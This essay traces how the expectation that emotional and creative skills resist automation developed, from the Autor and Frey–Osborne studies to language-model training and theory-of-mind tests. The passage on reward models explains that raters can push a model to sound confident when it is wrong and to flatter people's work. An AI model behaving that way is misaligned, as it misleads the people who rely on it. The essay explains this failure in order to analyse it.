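# Were Emotional and Creative Skills Ever Safe from Automation?

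## What does it mean to say that emotional and creative skills are safe from automation?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For about two decades before language models came into wide use, many economists and engineers who studied automation expected socio-emotional and creative skills to resist it longer than most. Socio-emotional skills are the abilities to understand, comfort, persuade, negotiate with and care for other people. Creative skills are the abilities to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. Language models (AI systems trained first to predict text and then to answer and act as people want) have put that expectation in doubt, because they write condolence letters, sales pitches and short stories on request.

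The expectation that emotional and creative skills are safe from automation began as a fairly narrow point about computer programs. It later became a forecast for a specific date, and then career advice that gave no date.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Much of the later work builds on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit, programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into code. The distinction has little to do with how hard people find the task. Adding up a ledger is routine, while reading messy handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic are non-routine, though most adults can do both. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Drivers, for example, cannot fully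 explain how they drive, so programmers cannot turn their explanations into code.

Their examples of routine work include record-keeping, calculation, sorting and repetitive assembly. Their non-routine examples include manual jobs such as cleaning and truck driving, as well as medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others, and persuading and selling. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in non-routine mental ones. Tasks that call for creativity or complex communication, they wrote, "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". The "yet" was deliberate, as they mention in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

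American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the account well. Autor and colleagues scored occupations on their tasks and ranked those scores against the distribution of jobs in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job's score rose 11.5 percentile points for interactive non-routine work, such as directing and planning, and fell 8.7 points for routine mental work. These shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

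Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An occupation bundles many tasks, so machines can take over some of them and leave the occupation with a different mix. This happened a good deal. By the 2003 estimates, task changes within occupations that kept the same name account for almost half of the rise in demand for college graduates that the task model explains.

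A machine can take over a person's work without matching everything the person did. The cash machine took over many of a bank teller's functions, although it cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while it counts out the notes. It may be enough that customers can do without what the machine leaves out.

### The Oxford forecast of 2013

Ten years later an economist and an engineer at Oxford tried to work out which whole occupations machines could take over. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, kept the economic core of the task model, a production function:

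Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) · L_NS^β

Here Q is output, L_S is labour in tasks that computers can take over, C is computer capital, and L_NS is labour in tasks that computers cannot take over. β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of L_NS. L_S and C are added inside the bracket, so either can replace the other. The bracket and L_NS are multiplied, so more of one makes each unit of the other more valuable.

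One more unit of irreplaceable labour (L_NS) adds roughly β · ((L_S + C) / L_NS)^(1−β) to output. If β is one half and the economy starts with 100 units of replaceable labour and computers combined (L_S + C) and 100 units of L_NS, the extra unit adds half a unit of output. If computers then become so cheap that firms buy enough to raise L_S + C to 400, the extra unit of irreplaceable labour adds a whole unit. For example, an inexpensive, thorough search of past cases makes an hour of a lawyer's judgement more productive. Meanwhile, pay for replaceable work falls with the price of the computer that can do it, which gives workers who are able to switch good reason to do so.

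The rise in pay for L_NS depends on C appearing in only one place in the formula. If machines could also do the work in L_NS, they would compete with people there too, and the formula would no longer imply rising pay. The result therefore depends heavily on which work is counted in L_NS.

Frey and Osborne counted fewer tasks as safe than their predecessors had. They argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task outside three groups, which they called engineering bottlenecks. These are tasks that engineers do not yet know how to automate, so they protect the jobs that require them. The three groups were perception and manipulation (handling irregular objects in cluttered places, for instance), creative intelligence and social intelligence. Persuasion was still considered safe, but legal writing and truck driving, both classed as non-routine in 2003, no longer were.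 Frey and Osborne knew that the limits of automation change. They recalled that Levy and Murnane, two of the three economists behind the task model, wrote in 2004 that it was hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous.

To link the bottlenecks to occupations, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores occupations on the knowledge, skills and abilities they demand. They had usable data on 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. For each, they asked whether the job's tasks could be specified well enough, given large amounts of data, for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only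 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

Next they picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often a job requires working in cramped spaces. The other six cover creative and social intelligence. The table gives their average levels, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the occupations rated at low and high risk.

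| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | What it measures | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Having unusual or clever ideas, or finding creative ways round a problem | 51 | 32 |
| Creative intelligence | Fine arts | Knowing how to compose, produce or perform music, dance, drama or visual art | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Noticing how others react and understanding why | 51 | 37 |
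| Social intelligence | Negotiation | Bringing people together and settling their differences | 44 | 30 |
| Social intelligence | Persuasion | Getting others to change their minds or their behaviour | 48 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support | 48 | 34 |

A classifier, a type of statistical program, learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine scores relate to a label of 1 or 0. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation. In a check over a hundred random splits of the labelled jobs, the classifier trained on one half and predicted the labels of the other. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

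That is a good score, but it measures how well the nine variables predict the labels the Oxford group gave the jobs, not whether those labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that one can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only once somebody has automated it.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% fell in the middle, and 33% was below 0.3. Most transport, office and production work was high risk. So were cashiers and telemarketers, who deal with people all day but, in the authors' view, do not need much social intelligence. Management, teaching, health care, the arts and the media were mostly low risk. Science and engineering were too, because they require originality. One example is mathematicians, who develop new principles.

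Frey and Osborne's 47% figure covers jobs that machines could become technically able to do in full over an unspecified number of years. They "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The figure doesn't account for wages, the price of equipment, regulation, or public acceptance. It also leaves out cases where machines take over part of a job and the worker spends the freed time on something else.

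Their reassurance about creative and social work came with limits too. They expected a first wave of automation, then a "technological plateau", and then a second wave once engineers had got past the creative and social bottlenecks. Until then, machines were unlikely to replace people in such work "over the next decade or two". Counted from September 2013, that period runs out somewhere between 2023 and 2033. Nor did they think creativity beyond machines as such. It was possible "in principle", they wrote, and they pointed to AARON, a program whose line drawings had hung in galleries, and to David Cope's EMI, which composed music in the manner of particular composers. The main obstacle they saw was a practical one, that people could not state what they value in creative work clearly enough to program it. (The two authors went back over the forecast in 2023.)

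### How the forecast became career advice

The 2013 paper ends with the advice that workers who want to win the race against technology "will have to acquire creative and social skills". Others soon added detail to this advice.

*Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015), a report for the British innovation charity Nesta, estimated how much of the workforce was creative and how exposed those workers were to automation. The researchers labelled 120 occupations by hand, 59 as creative (following a British government list) and 61 as not, and trained a classifier on the occupations' O*NET scores. The classifier rated about 21% of US employment and 24% of British employment as highly creative, a group that included artists and architects but also IT specialists and public relations professionals. Of these workers, 86% in the US and 87% in the UK faced low or no risk of automation.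 The researchers took this as strong confirmation that creative occupations are more "future-proof".

This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the risk figures come from the 2013 study, which had used originality and fine arts as signs that a job was hard to automate. A job that scored high on originality would therefore tend to look both creative and safe, regardless of what machines could later do. Bakhshi and colleagues warn that jobs people consider creative today "may not be so tomorrow", but they do so in a single sentence, which is harder to remember than the phrase "future-proof".

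The case for social skills had firmer support because it came from what employers had paid. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, sorted US occupations by how much mathematics and social skill they demand. Between 1980 and 2012, socially demanding jobs grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all jobs, while jobs that demanded a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs that demanded a lot of both, compared with 5.9% in jobs that demanded a lot of mathematics alone.

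Deming also compared two generations of young Americans aged 25 to 33. Among those who entered work in the mid-1980s, someone one standard deviation more sociable than average earned 2.0% more. Among those who entered in the mid-2000s, the figure was 3.7%. The associated increase in the likelihood of having a full-time job rose more sharply, from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. However, the measure of social skill was little more than how outgoing people said they were. The wage premium for cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1% but was still about four times as large as the premium for social skill.

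Deming explains why social skill paid more mainly in terms of teamwork. People who get on with others can divide up work more easily, so each does more of what he or she is best at. His explanation also assumes that computers are poor at social interaction, which he says has "at least so far" proven difficult to automate. The wage data end in 2012, when this was still true, so they cannot show what social skill would earn once computers were good at it.

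By 2026 the popular version of the claim had largely dropped the hedge. In June of that year the Associated Press published a guide to five skills worth cultivating, which ABC News carried as *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026). In it Maria Flynn, who heads the workforce nonprofit Jobs for the Future, says that the skills most resistant to displacement by AI are "the most distinctly human" ones, such as building relationships, resolving conflicts and motivating others. Her organisation calls them "durable skills" because they hold their value across economic shifts and technological change. This is a much larger claim than the one made in 2013, which covered only a decade or two, and Flynn makes it after the technology has already changed a great deal.

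### Three different claims

The experts in that article defend different claims, although they seem to agree, and evidence about one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

Colleen Adler, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, makes a claim about ability when she says that AI's tone "does not yet mimic human connection" and adds, "That could change." Frey and Osborne made the same kind of claim. Researchers can test it by giving people and machines the same task and comparing the results, ideally with judges who do not know who or what produced the work. Each result is about a particular system at a particular date. A 2023 model's failure is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, but a single clear success is enough to refute the claim that machines cannot do the task.

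Marco Iansiti, a professor at Harvard Business School, talks about acceptance. He recalls a nurse who looked after him in hospital and asks whether he would have let a robot do the same. He answers, "No. There was a human connection there". He wanted a person, and he could still want one even if the machine's care were faultless. Blind comparisons can't measure this preference because it concerns who does the work. Researchers have to tell people who or what is helping them and see whether their ratings or, better, their choices change. It is fairly easy to say no in an interview, so what someone does when the nurse is busy and the machine is free is stronger evidence.

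The third claim, about pay, is the one that matters to anybody choosing a career. Flynn makes it when she says that durable skills keep their value, and Iansiti makes it when he describes salespeople whose clients have trusted them and bought from them for ten years, a bond he thinks is hard to transfer to AI. Pay depends only partly on ability and acceptance. Bank tellers were better company than cash machines but still lost much of their work to them. The premium for these skills can also shrink as more people acquire them. In the worked example above, if so many people follow the career advice that L_NS rises from 100 to 400 while the bracket stays at 400, an extra unit of that labour again adds half a unit of output, and the gain from cheap computers is gone. Pay might survive even where machines do the work better, if people doing it give up less of other output than the machines would.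 Economists call this comparative advantage.

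## Why did experts expect machines to fail at these skills, and what changed?

Frey and Osborne expected creative and social tasks to remain hard to automate after 2013 because both depend on knowledge that people cannot put into words. Creative tasks require a sense of what makes one idea better than another, and social tasks require the common sense that people take for granted in each other. Machines would lack this knowledge as long as programmers had to write it down. Language models learned rough versions of both kinds from examples, without programmers having to spell them out.

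### Creative values that nobody could state

The argument about creativity comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, she distinguishes three ways of having a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Another is to explore an established style, like a street artist who draws new caricatures every day. The deepest is to change the rules of a style, so that people can have ideas that were unthinkable under the old rules.

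Computers could already do some of each. Putting two ideas side by side at random takes very little programming, and Boden writes that a computer could "merrily produce novel combinations till kingdom come". The drawing program AARON explored one style of line drawing well enough for the Tate to exhibit the results. David Cope's EMI explored the musical styles of Mozart, Stravinsky and others. Boden explains in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that EMI had a grammar of music and lists of "signatures", the melodic and harmonic habits typical of one composer, which it varied and interwove by general rules. It often wrote phrases nearly identical to a signature that Cope had left off the list. Boden thought, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), that programmers had come closer to a new Mozart than most people imagined.

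The harder part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A random pairing is worth keeping only if people find the link between the two ideas funny or illuminating, and even a joke with a good link can be in bad taste if it also reminds the listener of a tragedy. JAPE shows how much selection matters. The program used nine sentence patterns to make punning riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Its maker, Binsted, compared its riddles with those in published joke books. Children generally found the human jokes funnier, but the difference disappeared once she removed the riddles made from JAPE's weakest patterns. The joke books had already been through a similar selection, since their authors print only what they find reasonably funny.

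Programs that "evolved" coloured images also relied on people to judge the results. They made random changes to their own rules, and in each round a person, such as a gallery visitor, picked the most attractive patterns to breed from. Where people could state what they wanted, as in locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program could make the selection itself. Boden concluded in 1998 that evaluating new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them.

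Frey and Osborne adopted this argument and added that creative values change over time and differ between cultures. People would therefore still disagree about whether a computer was creative, even if somebody managed to program those values into it.

### Common sense that nobody had written down

On the social side, computers in 2013 struggled to recognise human emotion in real time, and had even more trouble responding to it intelligently. They also failed at a much easier version of the task, in which the whole interaction is typed.

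Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT launched ELIZA, the classic early chat program, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever the user typed into a question. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal of the forecast, gives the example of a user who mentions a friend's betrayal and gets the reply "Why do you feel betrayed?" ELIZA needed no information about friendship to ask that, because the user supplied all the content.

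Programs that had to supply content themselves soon went wrong. *Creative computing* (Irwin, 1995), an article about Boden's work, retells a story by a program called Tale-Spin. Henry Ant is thirsty and walks to the river bank, where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, is unable to call for help and drowns. Bill does nothing because the programmer had forgotten to include background knowledge that people use without realising it. Another rule would fix this story, but the next story would need a different rule, and nobody can list them all in advance.

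The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1990, tested chat programs in a format based on a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge held two typed conversations at once, one with a program and one with a person, and had to say which was which. Frey and Osborne reported in 2013 that even sophisticated programs had failed to convince the judges, largely because the programs lacked this unwritten common sense. Their reappraisal describes an apparent success from the early 2010s, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that fooled about a third of the judges in another contest. It posed as a boy from Odessa with poor English and no understanding of English culture, which gave the judges a reason to forgive what it didn't know.

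### How language models got round both obstacles

A language model starts out as a program for predicting text. In training, it reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next (in practice, models work with fragments of words). The training software then computes a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 3.9 if p was 0.02 and about 0.9 if p was 0.4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a body of text that Frey and Osborne say would take a thousand human lifetimes to read.

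Suppose some of those texts are stories in which a character falls into a river while a friend sits on the bank. In most of them, the friend shouts, jumps in or looks for a branch. A model that predicts such a reaction gets a lower penalty than one that predicts the friend will keep sitting there. Training therefore pushes the model towards the knowledge that Tale-Spin lacked, even if nobody has written down that people notice when their friends fall into rivers.

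The results can be uneven. One user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. In the script, George says that even a monkey could learn it, and Jerry replies, "Well, I'm not a monkey, I'm a comedian." The audience also laughs when Elaine orders a chicken salad, for no apparent reason. Frey and Osborne take this as a sign that the model had learned how a sitcom script should sound without deeply understanding humour. That may be true of ChatGPT in early 2023, but one misplaced laugh is weak evidence about later models.

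Prediction alone does not favour good writing over bad, because the training text contains plenty of both. Developers deal with this through preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters chose over alternatives. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one without having to explain why. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. A standard formula connects the scores to the choices:

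P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is about 0.45, the reward model's predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. If raters choose A more often than that, training widens the gap, and if they choose it less often, training narrows it. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would also give 0.69, and any two equal scores give 0.5.

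Developers then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, without ever producing a written definition of a good joke or a tactful letter. The reward model plays the same role as the gallery visitor who picked out the best images, but it can score millions of answers.

However, a reward model learns what raters like, which may differ from what is good or true. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer to a medical question with a hesitant correct one. Raters who cannot tell which is right may well pick the confident one, and the language model will learn to sound sure. Raters can also prefer a flattering comment on a poem to an honest one. Software can independently check some claims, such as whether a cited article exists, but it cannot look up whether a condolence letter is any good.

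The formula also reduces disagreement to a single number. If 69 raters in 100 prefer A, training pushes the model towards answers like A, even though the other 31 may have different or better taste. So Frey and Osborne's point about conflicting values still holds.

Models also pick up human mistakes. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), whom Frey and Osborne cite, found that the rate of humanlike fallacies in OpenAI's models rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 33% in GPT-3.5 and 34% in GPT-4, even as the models got better at the judgements that people get right. The three models differ in several ways, so we can't tell from these figures whether prediction or preference training caused the increase.

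### Where the 2013 reasoning went wrong

The obstacles were real. Chat programs did fail because they lacked common sense, and developers need to collect so many human judgements because nobody can write down what makes an answer good.

Frey and Osborne seem to have misjudged how machines could learn these skills. Their 2013 paper states that what computers can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules to direct them "in each possible contingency". On that view, machines cannot acquire knowledge that nobody can put into words.

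But they did not hold this view consistently. On the next pages they describe how Google improved its translation software by comparing its output with United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. Nobody had to define a good translation, because the experts had supplied so many examples. They thought data would let machines take over driving in much the same way, but did not extend the idea to taste or common sense.

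Following Boden, Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of benchmarking how subtle its jokes were. Boden's comment on the prospect was "don't hold your breath!" In 2023, Frey and Osborne returned to the passage and wrote, "We now have both." Text prediction had provided the knowledge, and preference training had provided the benchmark. They had described the solution correctly but misjudged how soon engineers would find it. They had also explicitly made their forecast for creative work conditional on engineers not finding a solution.

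### What they still considered safe in 2023

In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had "firmly believed" that, without major leaps, creative and social tasks would remain "safe havens for human workers". By then they thought that if people can do a task remotely, machines can potentially do it too. They also no longer considered creative work safe if it recombines existing ideas, and instead expected protection for work that depends on physical presence, long relationships, reliability or radical novelty. They did not present these as formal hypotheses, but each implies a prediction that evidence could refute.

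**Bodily presence.** Language models have no bodies, so Frey and Osborne expect people who can motivate and convince others in person to become more valuable. For example, they suggest that if AI writes everyone's love letters, the first date will matter more. Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same task, such as persuading patients to take their medicine, to a person in the room, a person on a video call and an AI on a screen, then comparing the results. The prediction fails if the AI does as well as the person in the room. The video call helps separate the effect of physical presence from the patients' wish for a human helper.

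Frey and Osborne's evidence compares people only with other people. They cite research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and that venture capitalists relied more on people they already knew when the pandemic moved their work online.

Frey and Osborne expect machines to take over brief, transactional dealings before long-standing ones. They report that Amazon gives leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI for smaller contracts. But Amazon's biggest clients may simply bring in enough money to pay for a person. If the length of the relationship protects account managers from automation, a firm that switches its accounts to AI should lose more old clients than new ones of the same size.

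Language models can be unreliable because they sometimes make things up, which is known as hallucination. In the first video demonstration of Google's Bard, the model made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School, where both authors work, they concluded that firms will mostly keep a human in the loop.

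Whether that pays depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a conversation with a customer costs $5 with a human agent and 10 cents with an AI, and the human gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of 100 and the AI in three. If each wrong answer costs the firm $100, the total cost per conversation is $6 for the human and $3.10 for the AI. If each wrong answer costs $1,000, the total is $15 for the human and $30.10 for the AI. This suggests that firms will keep people where mistakes are expensive, as long as the AI makes more of these mistakes than people do.

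Of the four, this one depends most on the date. Frey and Osborne wrongly suspected that the upper limit for language models might not be far above the models of 2023. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4. Hallucination has been a more lasting problem. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, still listed it among the important challenges in November 2025.

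**Radical novelty.** Frey and Osborne thought AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. Their main example is *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp bought from a plumbing supplier and presented as art. They argue that analysing impressionist paintings would not have led him to it. They ask what prompt he could have used to generate it, and what a developer should optimise for when the goal is something entirely new.

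This comes close to repeating the 2013 mistake, since raters can recognise a good idea without having described it beforehand. But Boden's 1998 paper contains a better argument for the same conclusion. When an idea departs too far from the accepted style, people are likely to find it unintelligible at first and reject it. A model that learns from first reactions would learn to avoid such ideas. Researchers could test this prediction by training a model only on material from before a certain date and checking whether it comes up with anything that people later hailed as a breakthrough.

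Even if the prediction is right, it applies to few jobs. Boden notes that most professional scientists, artists and jazz musicians make their living by exploring styles they inherited, and Frey and Osborne do not claim that machines will be unable to do that.

### McKinsey's revised dates

McKinsey's estimates show how far informed opinion moved. In 2017, the firm used expert assessments to estimate when technology would match the median person at various work abilities, and it revised those dates in 2023. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* attributes the change to the new models, and its *What's the future of generative AI* gives the approximate years.

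| Ability | Human level expected, 2017 estimate | Human level expected, 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 |

The date for creativity moved 25 years earlier, to the year McKinsey published the revision. The dates for social skills moved by 7 to 17 years. All of these dates are expert judgements, and none required a machine to pass a test. Since the experts revised one estimate by 25 years after only six years, their estimates for the early 2030s could easily be wrong too.

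Two years later, Yee and colleagues at McKinsey were still cautious about work that requires social skills. About two-thirds of US work hours require no physical abilities, and they estimated that around a third of these hours call for social and emotional skills, which they judged to be still mostly "beyond AI's reach". Their examples were a teacher who reads a student's expression and a salesperson who senses that a client is losing interest. Frey and Osborne, however, had written in 2023 that face recognition systems were already proving able to detect emotions. Yee and colleagues wrote that AI agents would need to interpret intention and emotion before they could take over much more of this work. They also raised the issue of acceptance, since customers, students and patients often prefer a human presence. Their estimates compare what existing technology can do with the proficiency each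 task demands, and do not directly test how well any particular model understands people.

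## Can language models work out what people think and feel?

McKinsey's dates rest on what experts believe technology can do. Testing the technology is more direct. Psychologists have spent decades testing theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to use that to predict their behaviour. Researchers now give many of the same tests to language models.

The best models answer written questions about other people's beliefs and feelings about as well as adults do, and sometimes better. They do worse when they have to act on what another person knows or can see. There is little evidence so far that higher test scores make them more useful to the people they talk to.

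### How a false-belief task works

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses a story about a taco truck. Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and plans to come back later for tacos. After she drives out of sight, Bob, the owner, moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The test question is where Alice will go to find it.

The right answer is Elm Avenue, because Alice doesn't know that the truck has moved. Someone who answers from their own knowledge will say Juniper Lane. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. Alice's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if it were true, a person could answer correctly by giving the truck's real location, without thinking about Alice at all.

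A model could still output "Elm Avenue" for a bad reason, such as always naming the first street in the story. Researchers therefore add a control story in which Alice watches Bob move the truck. The right answer is then Juniper Lane, so a model that always names the first street will fail.

Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation for correct answers. In the best-known version of the task, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room. This version dates from the 1980s, and the text that models learn from contains many retellings of it, so a model may have learned how such stories usually end.

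### How the scores rose

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tried to deal with both problems. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks by hand, so that no model could have memorised them. Each task came with matching true-belief controls and reversed versions. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 11 models, the oldest solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly what six-year-olds managed in earlier studies.

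False beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a battery of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with faux pas. For example, a guest might call a vase ugly without knowing that the host made it. To recognize the faux pas, a reader has to infer that the guest didn't know. GPT-4 could make this inference, but its answers were too cautious to commit to it, so its score understated its ability. LLaMA2 beat the human participants on this test, but its score overstated its ability, apparently because it tended to answer that people don't know things, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

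People also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. "Alice thinks that Bob believes that Carol knows" has three levels, or orders. Street and colleagues wrote tests that go up to the sixth order, and Sahin and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed at an adult level on them.

Tests of emotional intelligence come closer to what people do at work. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in December 2024 and January 2025. One question is what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, you have a meeting in ten minutes when a colleague bursts into tears while telling you about his dismissal, and you must choose among five responses.

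The models averaged 81% on the tests and people averaged 56%, but the human figure comes from earlier samples, mostly students, that psychologists used to validate the tests. The answer keys come from experts and from theories of emotion and conflict, so a score of 81% means that the models agree with psychologists more often than a typical student does. It doesn't show whether the models' answers would make an upset colleague feel better.

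The original questions are available online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But remembering the answers would not be enough to write a sound new test of emotional knowledge. In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both the new and the original versions. The two were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match).

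Multiple-choice questions also show the model the right answer among the wrong ones. Babarczy and colleagues instead asked open questions about short stories. In one, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors are sure he will lie, but he truthfully says that the tanks are in the mountains. The model is asked why he said this. A full answer has to explain the double bluff, in which he tells the truth because he expects his captors not to believe it.

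Overall, GPT-4o scored about as well as 30 university students, and on the stories about mental states both averaged at least 1.84 points out of 2. Four older or smaller models did clearly worse. The researchers then added irrelevant details, such as that the prisoner had suffered a concussion. The students' scores dropped by a statistically significant amount and GPT-4o's did not. This is weak evidence of an advantage for GPT-4o, because the difference between the two drops was not significant. Each version of the stories also had only about ten human readers, none native speakers of English.

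The broadest of the 2026 tests has more than 8,000 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) used it in *CogToM* to compare 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The Llama-2 models of 2023 got about half the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80%. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and figurative language.

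On questions about what another person can see from where they are, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The human experts who checked these questions agreed on every answer. Even GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a task about what a character knows from what they have seen, which most children master early. It scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions, which children learn later.

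Tong and colleagues conclude that models imitate theory of mind from patterns in text instead of building it from perception, as children do. That would explain the reversed order, since people write a lot about hidden feelings and little about which side of a cup someone else can see. But the models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, which probably lowered their scores most on questions about spatial layout.

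### Small changes to the story

High scores on a standard test are less impressive if a small change to the test ruins them. Babarczy and colleagues recount how, in 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered false-belief stories in ways that should not mislead most adults. In one variant, he made a container transparent, so the character could see what was inside and no longer had a false belief. Models of the GPT-3 generation often answered as if she still had one. Several such changes sharply reduced accuracy.

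Newer models did better but were still not fully reliable. Sclar and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates stories in which characters enter, leave, talk to each other and move things, and searches for the combinations that are hardest for a model. Sahin and colleagues report that on these stories GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. A determined tester can therefore easily find stories that defeat a model. But these figures are a poor guide to how often the model would fail on the stories people bring to it, because the program chose its stories for their difficulty.

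People fail some altered versions too, as Strachan and colleagues found. A drop in a model's score is therefore evidence of a difference from people only if people were tested on the same altered stories, which many of these studies did not do. Some of the failures also have little to do with minds, such as when a model misses the fact that people can see through glass. Babarczy and colleagues describe work by Pi and colleagues (2024), who added hints that spelled out the missing everyday inference and found that some of the errors went away.

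In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a person with a theory of mind has one set of principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and applies it everywhere. They tested whether GPT-4o does this too, using two small worlds with the same logical structure.

In one world, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The model is told what Jason believes about the contents and which fruit he likes, and predicts which container he will open. In the other world, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The box corresponds to the early film and the basket to the late one, so every situation in one world has a matching situation in the other.

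The researchers ran all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions were closer to a formal model of human reasoning than to simpler rules, such as "he always takes the nearest". But the correlation between its predictions about fruit and its predictions about films was only 0.48. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o an action and asked what the character must believe, its answers matched fairly well across the two worlds (0.78), but they hardly matched when the question was what the character must want (0.18).

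Part of this mismatch may be reasonable. Many people would walk 50 steps for an orange but would not wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance, and the researchers suspect that the switch from distance to time weakened GPT-4o's results. They also compared GPT-4o with a formal model of human judgement rather than with people who had answered both sets of questions. GPT-4o's inconsistency within a single world is harder to explain away. If it inferred certain beliefs and desires from Jason's walk to the basket, it should have predicted from them that he would walk there, but it often did not.

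The test used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to behave similarly but tested none.

### What happens inside a model

We can't tell from test scores alone how a model gets its answers. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Kosinski, recommends the approach of researchers who study animals. These researchers try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before they credit an ape or a crow with a theory of mind. With a language model, researchers can also examine its internal workings.

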